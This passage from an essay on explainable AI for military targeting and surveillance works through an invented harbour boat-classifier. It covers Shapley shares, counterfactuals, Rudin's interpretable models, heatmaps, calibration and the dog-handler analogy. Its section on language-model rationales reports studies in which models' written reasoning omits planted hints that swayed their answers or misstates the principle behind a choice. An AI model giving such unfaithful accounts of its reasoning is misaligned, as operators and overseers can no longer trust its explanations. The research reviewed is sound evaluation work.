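| Both | 0.80 |

Two cues can arrive in only two orders, so each order counts for half:

deck shape: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40

missing signal: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30

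The shares add up neatly. The starting score of 0.10 plus 0.40 plus 0.30 gives the 0.80 on the screen.

Now a drone shows that the shape on the deck is a winch. Without the deck shape, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.20. An operator who reads the share as "what I lose if this cue is false" subtracts 0.40 from 0.80 and expects a score of 0.40. If the system raises an alert at 0.35, the operator will think the alert stands when it should have disappeared.

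The operator goes wrong because much of the score depends on the two cues occurring together. Separately, the cues raise the score by 0.20 and 0.10, and these increases would bring it to 0.40. The remaining 0.40 is added only when both cues are present. Shapley's rule credits each cue with half of this remainder, but removing either cue removes all of it.

A cue's share can also overstate how far the score would fall without that cue. Suppose either cue alone raises the score from 0.10 to 0.80, and the second adds nothing. Each then has a share of 0.35, but discrediting one leaves the score at 0.80.

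In both cases the shares are correct but do not answer the operator's question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that LIME and SHAP both assume a linear structure. A list of shares that add up cannot show that two cues work only as a pair. A display could instead report the score without each cue, for example "without deck shape, 0.20". For ten cues this takes ten extra runs of the model, whereas exact Shapley shares require the scores for all 1,024 combinations.

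The 0.20 is the score the classifier would have given a boat with an empty deck, although a winch is itself evidence for a trawler. The figure also depends on how the software removes a cue. It may paint in an empty deck, blur the area or insert the decks of other boats, and each method can give different scores and therefore different shares.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the label. Software finds one by searching for a small change that moves the score across the threshold. If the harbour system needs a score of 0.50 to apply the label, the search would find that the label disappears if either the deck shape is removed or the receiver picks up a signal.

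This avoids the misreading of shares because it shows directly what would happen if a cue were false. However, a display that shows only one of the two changes may give the impression that the other cue did not matter. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, raises a related problem with loans. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with less debt, or with a better-paid job. The useful answer is the one she can act on more easily, and the bank usually doesn't know which that is. For an operator, the relevant difference is how hard each cue is to check. The signal may take a minute to check by radio, while a second look at the deck may require a drone.

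Example-based explanations present other cases instead of cues. The software may retrieve the training pictures that the model treats as most similar to the new one, or estimate which training pictures most influenced the result. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes a variant, for one type of classifier, that finds the nearest cases on the border between two categories. These cases show roughly how close the new case came to getting the other label.

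Suppose the operator sees the five training pictures closest to the boat off the harbour, and all five show large grey vessels in another climate. This suggests that the system was trained on few boats like the local ones, which no heatmap would reveal. But the pictures don't show which features the model used to match them. It may have used the deck, the haze or the camera angle.

### Rudin's case for readable models

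Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the demand for faithfulness further. She thinks that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and build interpretable ones, whose form is restricted so that people can follow the steps. The explanation is then faithful because it is the model's actual computation.

She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the original model perfectly, it could replace that model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

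This argument works well against a simple model meant to imitate a complicated one, but it is less convincing against narrower statements. "Without the deck shape, the score is 0.20" leaves out almost everything about the classifier but can still be exactly true, and an operator dealing with one boat may not need a complete explanation.

Rudin's better argument is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs and still be wrong about their cause. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the simple model could match the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does. Similarly, if all the patrol boats on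 a coast are grey, "because it is grey" may predict the harbour system's labels very well even though the system responds to the shape of the hull. Engineers can check which feature the system uses by changing only the boat's colour in the picture.

Rudin illustrates the weakness of heatmaps with a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map of the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture the network used, but not why that part should suggest a dog rather than a musical instrument. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers never see that the map for a wrong label would have looked just as convincing.

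A buyer of a harbour system could apply this test by also requesting the map for "fishing boat". If both maps highlight the foredeck, the operator can use them to decide where to look, but not which label to prefer.

Rudin also points out that people often have to combine a score with information that the model lacks. Judges are supposed to weigh the seriousness of the current crime themselves because COMPAS does not consider it, but she suspects that many of them don't know that the score leaves it out. A readable model would let them see the omission. An operator who hears that the fishing fleet has just left port faces the same problem, because the right adjustment depends on whether the score already reflects the fleet's departure.

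Her own discussion of the X-ray case gives her opponents some support. She reports that the network had picked up the word "portable", which appeared in the images and indicated the type of equipment. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, but so would a post-hoc explanation. Imperfect explanations can evidently reveal some serious flaws.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

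Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must make more mistakes than opaque ones, an assumption that leads many people to accept opaque models. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated its call for proposals on explainable AI with a chart that showed more accurate methods as less explainable. Rudin points out that the chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

Her own evidence comes mainly from data made up of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or the record of an electrical cable. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. On data from a county in Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to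 those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

She also offers a reason to expect such results. A finite dataset often allows many models that are about equally accurate. If these models are numerous and varied enough, they probably include one that people can read. She presents this as a theory that still needs confirmation, and admits that finding the readable model can be computationally very hard.

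*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* disagrees, arguing that readable models cannot adequately represent many interesting real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* criticizes the idea of a readable model because nobody has defined it rigorously, and argues that such models need explanations too. Rudin agrees that no single definition will fit every field, but thinks people can still define readability for a particular field. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* sides with her, and suggests that opaque models are popular partly because they take little effort to build.

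The two sides disagree less about images than these statements suggest. Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm affects performance on raw data such as the pixels of a photograph or a sound file. For images, she proposes building the explanation into the neural network. During training, a "prototype" network selects parts of training pictures as typical of a category, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It classifies a new picture by measuring how closely parts of the picture resemble these prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are harder to train but have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

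A prototype network for boats could show the operator a shape on the deck alongside the gun mount that the network matched it to. This is more informative than a heatmap, because the operator can see what the classifier took the shape to be and may recognise that it is really a winch. But the network also learns how to measure similarity during training, so the operator still doesn't know whether it compared the shapes' outlines, their shadows or the grey paint.

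For the harbour system, then, the case for readable models is strongest at the fusion stage, where the inputs are a few meaningful facts. A hypothetical scoring rule gives three points for a gun on deck and one for a missing signal, subtracts two for a slow, looping course, and raises an alert at three. If the gun turns out to be a winch, the operator takes off three points and sees that the alert should be cancelled. In a plain sum, a cue's share is exactly how much the total would change without it, which is also how an operator would naturally read it.

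A plain sum may be less accurate if two cues together are stronger evidence than their separate effects suggest. In the earlier example, the deck shape alone multiplies the odds of the starting score by about 3.9, and the missing signal alone multiplies them by 2.25. A model that multiplies by both factors, as a standard points-based model does when it converts points into a probability, would give a boat with both cues a score of 0.49 instead of 0.80. The designers could add a line to the rule for boats with both cues, which would make the rule slightly longer to read. They would first need enough data to know whether the combination indicates patrol boats in general or only did so in the training pictures.

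Rudin would like governments to consider banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems hard to object to in a defence contract, since it would at least force the supplier to try an interpretable model.

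### Heatmaps on a submarine's screen

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows how heatmaps might help with an ambiguous label. In its example, a submarine on a surveillance mission scans its surroundings with a camera on a mast. Software finds three vessels and labels two as civilian. It cannot classify the third, so it draws a red box around that vessel and warns the officer that a wrong choice could harm either the submarine or civilians.

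The officer clicks a button, which the system logs, and sees one heatmap for the military label and another for the civilian one. The screen also shows that a military vessel on this course would trigger a prediction of an attack, while a fishing boat would trigger only a collision-avoidance rule. The military heatmap highlights the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon for hunting whales, and orders the submarine to dive to a safe depth.

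The white paper applies part of this to a real image. A classifier trained on a database of fighting ships scored a photograph of a whaling ship at 28 per cent for "training ship" and 20 per cent for "patrol boat". Heatmaps from the RISE method associated the harpoon with the military label and the rigging with the civilian one. Unlike the husky and flute maps, these two highlighted different parts of the ship.

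The study illustrates the benefit but does not test it. The authors conclude that the operator can "confidently resolve the situation", but the officer is imaginary, the screen is a schematic drawing, and they deliberately chose the photograph. The officer in the story also identifies the harpoon by zooming in, which the warning alone might have prompted. A test would have to compare officers with and without the heatmaps on a range of pictures, including some where the heatmap points to the wrong place.

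The example may be easier than a real watch in two ways. First, it counts "training ship" as a rather civilian category, but many navies operate training ships, so a higher score for that label would not have settled the vessel's status. Second, the system requested help only because both scores were low. The whaling ship was apparently unlike anything in the training data, but a classifier can also give an unfamiliar object a high score. If it had given this ship 95 per cent for "patrol boat", the low-confidence warning would not have appeared.

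### Rationales written by language models

The same white paper outlines a chat-like assistant that helps an operator pick out targets on land, and language models have been added to real targeting software such as the US military's Maven system. A language model can produce what looks like the explanation an operator wants, in ordinary sentences, such as that a boat is a patrol boat because it has a gun on its foredeck. But this explanation is another output of the same opaque model, and it may have little to do with how the model produced the label.

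Suppliers may also use "faithful" to mean true to the picture rather than true to the model. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) counts a step in a model's reasoning as visually faithful if it correctly describes the picture. "There is a gun on the foredeck" would pass if there is a gun, whether or not the gun affected the label. This is a useful check on the stated grounds for a classification, but it can't reveal a model that was right by accident.

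Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) says that information in the prompt should influence the answer through this written reasoning. In an unfaithful case, the information influences the answer directly, and the written reasoning has no effect on it. One way to test for this is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

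#### Tests with planted hints

In another common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an influential 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often than other models.

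Young repeated the exercise with 12 models whose parameters are public, 498 questions and six types of hint, which took 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of those that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user. This is worrying for military use, because an operator who types that he is expecting a patrol boat gives the model such a hint.

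A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so an operator who reads just the answer would miss most of them. The exact rates may depend on the method of classification. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

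#### Tests that edit the picture

Tests with images are closer to the harbour system. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) treated a model's explanation as a claim to check. They asked the model a question about a picture and requested its reasons. They then used other software to change the feature the model had cited, for instance by turning a yellow traffic light green, and asked again. The model scored a point only if its new answer fitted the change and its new explanation reflected it. Across 120 picture questions, the average scores of five models ranged from 0.44 to 0.67.

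These scores partly reflect the test itself. A second language model planned the edits and judged the answers, and replacing it lowered the best model's score from 0.67 to 0.56. An explanation can also be faithful even if the answer stays the same after an edit. If a boat has both a gun and a naval flag, a model that cites both may reasonably keep the label after an edit removes the gun.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) starts from the picture instead of the explanation. The researchers used an image editor to remove single objects from about 3,400 pictures, which gave some 5,300 test cases. In each case, eight models answered a question about the original picture and the edited one. The researchers measured how far the removal shifted the probabilities of the possible answers, and checked whether the explanation mentioned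 the object. A faithful explanation should mention the objects whose removal shifts the probabilities most.

The link was weak. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the average correlation between the size of the shift and a mention of the object was 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other. When they reasoned first, it was 0.20 and 0.13. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation, so an operator could infer little from a mention of the gun about how much the gun mattered.

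Explanations written after the answer did better, which is surprising because people might expect reasoning that comes first to have more influence. Noise may explain part of the gap. When the researchers had the editor redraw pictures without removing anything, one model's answers still shifted by an average of 0.08 when it reasoned first and 0.03 when it answered first. Removing an object shifted them by 0.14 and 0.10, respectively. Random shifts weaken any correlation, and they were larger when the model reasoned first.

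On a simpler measure in the same study, the models looked about 90 to 95 per cent faithful. This measure counted a failure only when removing an object changed the model's preferred answer and neither explanation mentioned the object, and most removals did not change the answer. A supplier could truthfully advertise this higher figure and still mislead buyers.

#### Whether the reasons help to predict the model

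Mayne and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer questions based on seven datasets, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other language models then had to predict the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

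gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an observer whose predictions improve from 70 to 79 per cent correct has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar test to human observers as well.

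The gain does not show that the models were reporting their own workings. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points worse, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still delivered roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of the problem, which any capable model could write.

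Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all the observers predicted wrongly. In one case GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Somebody who had read the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. An operator who reads that a system withheld a label because the hull number was illegible could be misled in the same way about how the system will treat the next boat.

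These results are averages, and they come from short descriptions in words. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also criticise the hint tests, because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves less for such tests to measure.

Written reasoning may be more reliable for some military tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Working out whether a boat could have covered the distance between two sightings takes several steps, so a model may well depend on what it writes. Recognising a gun in a photograph probably does not, so the model could settle on a label first and then write a paragraph about the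 barrel and the mounting.

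## The view that operators need to know when a system fails, not why

An operator may know when to distrust a label without knowing what produced it. If tests have shown that the harbour system mistakes winches for gun mounts in haze, she can disregard its labels on hazy days even if she knows nothing about how the model works. The philosopher Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that soldiers need this kind of knowledge far more than they need explanations.

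### Why explanations may be of little use in combat

Wood points out that many weapons are simple enough to need no added explanation. An anti-radiation missile homes in on signals from radar stations and jammers. A close-in weapon system, which shoots down missiles near a ship, relies mainly on the speed and heading of approaching objects. Soldiers learn in training when such weapons work and when they cause accidents, and can use that knowledge without being able to design or repair the weapons. Opacity can also be harmless. AI pilots in a DARPA competition outperformed humans in several aspects of close-range air combat, and their software was almost certainly opaque, but Wood sees little risk of a mistaken target in a fight between two jets.

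Software that labels boats is a harder case, and systems of this kind have spread. US combatant command headquarters around the world now use the Maven Smart System, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In an earlier demonstration, a team of 20 used it for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* describes today's systems as mostly narrow applications that help people process data. But a narrow system can still be opaque, as the boat classifier is.

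For systems that really are opaque, Wood thinks explanations mainly help designers and investigators. A designer who can see why a model gave an output can correct a fault sooner, and an investigator can trace an accident to its cause. Both have time, and the designer can change the model, whereas the operator has little time and can only decide what to do with one output.

He argues that an explanation in combat will be either too short or too long. A short one leaves out some of the many subtle factors behind a label, possibly including the one the system got wrong. It may also mislead, as the matching heatmaps for a husky and a flute would. A long one takes more time than combat allows and may require soldiers to be computer scientists.

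This assumes that a useful explanation must cover everything that influenced the model, but the operator could act on the score without knowing about the deck shape, or on a note saying that nobody has read the hull number. Wood is right, though, that neither the score nor the note would reveal a factor that the display's designers had not thought to include.

Wood's last worry is that explanations could make armed forces overconfident. If a system explains its outputs, an armed force may assume that anyone who has trained on a similar system can operate it, or that any sensible person can do so by reading the explanations critically. Armed forces could then treat explainability as a formality before deployment. Experiments can test whether explanations make individual operators rely too much on a machine, but not easily whether they lead armed forces to cut training, and Wood offers no evidence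 on the effect on training.

### How the argument changes when a human can intervene

The value of an explanation also depends on when a human can still step in. With a human "off the loop", a weapon completes its mission without supervision, so nobody would read explanations produced during the mission. Wood adds that explanations would not help much before launch either, because nobody knows in advance at what angle or in what light the weapon will meet its targets. A complete list of relevant factors would be unmanageable, and a shortened one would leave out cases that may occur.

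With a human "on the loop", the system acts unless the human overrides it. With a human "in the loop", the human controls at least some of its functions or targeting decisions. Wood grants that explanations could in principle help in both arrangements, but raises the same objections in each case.

The time pressure differs, however, because an attack goes ahead if a person on the loop reads slowly, whereas slow reading delays an attack that needs a person's approval. The harbour system only labels boats, so any response waits for the operator or her commander. Wood's point about time applies to her only on nights when the boat itself leaves her no time to read.

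Knowing when the system fails is also more useful to the operator than to someone who launches an autonomous weapon, who can use that knowledge only once, to decide where and when to release the weapon. The operator can apply it to every label, and she can radio the boat if a label looks doubtful.

### Handlers and working dogs

Wood's alternative is to train a person closely with one system, or a small group of linked systems, until that person can predict its behavior. He compares this person to the handler of a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, and dogs occasionally do something unexpected. Armed forces use them anyway, because a handler who knows a dog well can usually tell when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know far more about what drives dogs in general and still be worse at predicting that particular dog.

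Wood's dog, Buddy, sniffs in six ways that Wood can tell apart. One means that Buddy thinks there might be food. Another means that he knows there is and hopes to reach it before Wood can stop him. Wood then needs to leash him at once, because some human food is poisonous to dogs. Wood could tell a stranger that this second kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what to compare it with. An operator who reads that a deck shape is "a weaker match than usual" has the same problem if she has never seen the usual matches.

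Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, describes what this would require. Handlers would take part in the system's training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system themselves. In the field, they would decide whether the law permits its use in each situation and bear responsibility for the results. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults. Giving a finished classifier to a new operator would not be enough, just as buying a trained dog does not ensure that it will obey its new owner.

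Wood acknowledges that the analogy with dogs has limits. A fault in one AI system can spread through a network to many weapons, and an enemy can poison the data from which a system learns. An AI system's mistake may also indicate a larger fault, whereas a dog's mistake tends to arise from particular circumstances. Wood concedes that explanations may help a handler who already knows the system well, but they may also dull her instincts, and he thinks only research on real teams can settle whether they help.

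A classifier gives its operator much less information for judging whether it is wrong than a dog gives its handler. Buddy the dog moves differently when he is after food, but the harbour screen may show 0.80 whether the label is right or wrong. The errors can also be hard to spot. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in a US Air Force trial of AI tools that draft courses of action, the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to consider which sensor suited the weather.

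Handlers also learn by seeing what happens next. Wood soon finds out whether there was food, but the harbour operator may never learn what most of the boats were. And if the supplier replaces the model after a few weeks, her instincts will be based on a system no longer in use.

### Judgment as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera also consider what the handler knows about herself. They treat judgment as a resource that fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. Experienced commanders use less of it on a given decision. They argue that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should first look for a deterministic system or a subordinate to take over some of the work, and use an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making the critical decisions.

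In Wood and Rebera's example, an enemy is mobilising, and a commander can cope with the present threats but not with a second front. She might let software analyse part of the surveillance data, or let it launch interceptors at incoming missiles by itself. If she ends the day with plenty of capacity for judgment left, she delegated too early. Wood and Rebera add that nobody should deploy a system without at least a minimal understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be.

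The rule about judgment would be hard to follow because nobody can measure how much judgment a commander has left, and exhausted people often misjudge their own exhaustion. A commander who ends the day with almost none also has no reserve for an emergency that night. Wood and Rebera expect superiors to take decisions away from people who are unfit to make them, but this helps only if the superior notices the problem. The requirement to know a system's mistakes is easier to apply because testers can measure and record many of them.

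### What the operator sees in real time

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, which gives an operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives her the logic or factors behind a past output. According to the report, people under time pressure are likely to rely mainly on the display. Explanations would mostly improve their general understanding of the system, which would help them on later occasions.

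A transparent display for the boat off the harbour might show that the system is still tracking it, that the last clear image is six minutes old, and that the haze is thicker than in any of the tests. An explanation would show that the deck shape raised the score.

The display should also show how uncertain the system's assessment is, and the report describes several levels of uncertainty. The data may be doubtful because of the haze, and the classification because winches resemble gun mounts. It may also be unclear where the boat will go next and whether a warning would turn it away. A single score of 0.80 covers at most the uncertainty in the data and the classification.

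The report cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people worked with an intelligent agent whose display showed increasing amounts of information. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct use of its advice by 11 per cent and correct rejection of it by 12 per cent. Adding its uncertainty as well increased these by a further 2 and 14 per cent. Information about uncertainty therefore mainly helped people reject bad advice, which fits Wood's view. But the displays that worked better also included the agent's reasoning, so the experiment does not show that an operator can do without reasons.

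The National Academies report leaves to future research the harder problem of how to show an operator that a system is close to its limits when the system itself cannot detect this.

### How often a flag is right

Testers can give the operator a more useful number than the score. In an invented test of the harbour system, 100 of the 2,000 passing boats are armed. The system flags 90 per cent of the armed boats and 5 per cent of the rest.

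armed boats flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90

other boats flagged: 0.05 × 1,900 = 95

share of flags that are right: 90 / (90 + 95) = 49 per cent

Slightly more than half of the flags are wrong, because unarmed boats far outnumber armed ones. The system still sorts 1,895 of the 2,000 boats correctly, so the supplier could advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. A system that never flagged anything would also be 95 per cent accurate, but it would miss every armed boat.

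Suppose somebody then fits dummy guns to fishing boats as decoys, and the false-flag rate rises to 10 per cent. The system still flags 90 armed boats, but it now also flags 190 unarmed ones. Only 90 of the 280 flags, or 32 per cent, are right.

The screen may show 0.80 for a boat in either situation. If the score were calibrated, 80 per cent of the boats that receive it would be armed. The figure of 49 per cent does not prove that it is miscalibrated, because it is an average over all flags. As *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out, an item just above the threshold may be less likely to belong to the category than one that scores almost 1. To check calibration, testers have to group the flags by score. The 185 flags from the first test might divide like this:

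| Score | Flags | Armed boats | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 65 | 35 | 54% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 40 | 35 | 88% |

A boat with a score of 0.80 falls in the middle group, where 54 per cent were armed. The score is too high, and the developers could recalibrate the system to display 0.54 instead. That figure is still rough because the group has only 65 flags, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 66 per cent. The decoys would also make the recalibrated score wrong. If 35 of the 95 extra false flags they caused fell in this group, only 35 of its 100 flags would be right.

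#### Correcting the score when conditions change

Software can correct for some changes by itself. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines prevalence shift as a change in how common each category is, without a change in what the members of each category look like. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that such shifts cause poor calibration and other problems in medical image classification. It recommends estimating how common each category is where the system will operate, recalibrating the scores, and then resetting the rule for acting on them.

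One way to make this estimate is to count the flags. If the system flags 280 boats in 2,000, and it still flags 90 per cent of armed boats and 5 per cent of others, then about 212 boats must be armed:

0.90 × 212 + 0.05 × 1,788 ≈ 280

On that estimate, 191 of the 280 flags are correct, or 68 per cent. But if decoys caused the extra flags, there are still only 100 armed boats and the true figure is 32 per cent. In that case, the correction has made the operator more confident when she should have become less so, because the decoys changed what unarmed boats look like. Somebody has to inspect some of the boats to find out whether decoys caused the extra flags.

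A handler might sense the change, as Wood hopes, but probably not quickly. Suppose she learns the truth about ten flags a week. She can expect about five to be right before the decoys and three afterwards. But even without decoys, three or fewer would be right by chance in about one week in five.

In the same example, checking all 2,000 boats at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, while checking only the 185 flagged boats would take 31. But the operator would then miss the ten armed boats among the 1,815 that the system did not flag. The decoys raise the checking time to 47 hours, so a busy operator would have less time for each flag when more of the flags were wrong.

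### Passing the test for the wrong reasons

Knowing when a system fails can be enough if testers have covered the conditions that matter. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley imagines a system that is 90 per cent accurate overall but may fail every time in poor visibility. If it never fails in clear weather, then only a tenth of its tests took place in poor visibility. On a coast that is foggy half the time, the system would be right only half the time. An operator who knows that it fails in fog can use it on clear days and ignore it in fog, without knowing why it fails.

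Real systems may show a similar pattern. Katie Livingstone reported in Air Force Times in 2026 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These were Pentagon figures that Bloomberg had published in 2024, so newer versions may do better.

Failures in conditions that nobody has tested are more dangerous. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a system that first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, but its confidence was still 90 per cent. An operator who had only the score would have had no warning, whereas a handler who had seen the training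 data would have known that the new angle was unfamiliar, which supports Wood.

The handler would miss some flaws too. Boothby asks in his Lieber Institute article whether good test results are enough when a system may have passed for the wrong reasons, as a classifier would if it recognised the naval quay. Results from operations may not expose such a flaw either. In another of Motley's examples, a system picks the wrong building for an air strike, but enemy fighters happen to be there too, so the operators may never learn that the system failed.

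One reply is to test more realistically. Boothby wants tests to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks that the system will handle in use, and says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make it go wrong. For an opaque model, nobody can be sure that the list is complete. Testing every combination of factors is also impossible. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as clear, hazy and foggy, give 59,049 combinations, far more than the 2,000 boats in the test. Wood's handlers, who try to break the system, would choose combinations more cleverly than a random test, but they can only try what occurs to them.

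Another option is to have the system warn the operator when it fails. Boothby wants testers to check that it will reliably report when it is not operating as designed. But he also notes that a system can operate as designed and still do its task incorrectly. A classifier that relies on the quay would do this, so it would have no fault to report.

Commanders can also restrict an opaque system to conditions in which it has done well. Wood and Rebera suggest that users who only partly understand a system limit where and when it operates and choose cautious settings. Such limits protect well against fog but less well against decoys, because an enemy who learns which conditions make the system fail can create them inside the permitted area.

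The most convincing reply is Wood's own, that engineers should use explanations before deployment. If a heatmap shows them that the classifier relies on the quay, they can retrain it, or at least instruct operators not to trust its labels for boats at sea. The operator then needs only the instruction, but the engineers had to learn why the system fails before they could give it. If they miss the flaw, the operator has a record of good test results and no sign of trouble, unless her display shows what the system is responding to or she can get a good look at the boat herself.

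## The view that understanding depends on the person, the task and the complexity

Some researchers argue that no explanation is good or bad in itself. An engineer who learns that the harbour classifier relies on the naval quay can retrain it, but an operator watching a boat approach cannot, and may only want to know whether the label in front of her is wrong. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues write that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) gives the example of a doctor who describes a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level indicators, but can take a colleague through the technical steps from the symptoms and test results.

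On this view, reasons the user can check, a faithful account of the model and a record of its failures may each be the right explanation for some users. This is hard to put into a contract, because a supplier can't work out what to build from a requirement that explanations suit the user. The contract also has to state who the user is, what they have to do, and how to tell whether they have understood.

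### Answering the operator's question

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) give five answers to the question of why a certain car is red: it reflects light at wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres, somebody painted it red, nobody painted it blue, red is the owner's favourite colour, and the dealer had only red cars. All five could be true at once. A pupil in a physics lesson needs the first answer, while police who have been looking for a blue car with that number plate need the second.

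Besold and Uckelman attribute to Robert Nozick the view that explanation is a relation between facts that holds regardless of what anyone knows or wants. They reject this view, objecting that it cannot distinguish explanations from other true reasons. A defender could answer that all five reasons explain the colour, and that the listener's situation only determines which are worth mentioning. This dispute matters little for the harbour display, because its designers have to choose among true reasons either way.

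The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in the 1970s that a why-question usually contains an unstated contrast. An operator who asks why the screen shows "armed patrol boat" may want to know why it doesn't show "fishing boat", and the answer might be that there is a gun-like shape on the deck. If the operator wants to know why the label appeared now and not ten minutes ago, the answer might be that the haze has thinned enough for the camera to pick out the deck. If the operator wants to know why the similar boat beside it didn't get the same label, the answer might be that neither boat broadcasts a signal but the other one's deck is bare. A heatmap of the labelled boat would at best help answer the first of these questions.

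Besold and Uckelman hold that a practical explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the listener to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. By this standard, the operator understands the label if she has an answer to her own question that she can use. If she is told "The deck shape could also be a winch", she knows to send the drone. "The score passed the threshold" is more like telling a child "because I said so", which Besold and Uckelman count as a reason but not an explanation.

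The third condition needs to be stricter for military use. Rounding 0.796 to 0.80 does no harm, but replacing "a shape that resembles a gun mount" with "a gun" removes the doubt that would have made the operator check. A reasonable rule is that a simplification is unacceptable if correcting it would change what the operator does next.

An explanation can also contain too much for its listener. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA of research on explanation, draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. These rules imply that explaining something people already understand can suggest to them that they haven't understood it. If the display tells an experienced officer every night that patrol boats carry guns on the foredeck, she may start to wonder whether she has missed something.

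Another drawback of tying explanation to questions is that operators don't always know what to ask. An operator who hasn't been told that the training pictures included hardly any trawlers has no reason to ask about this gap, and a system that only answers her questions will never give her that information.

### Knowing what depends on what

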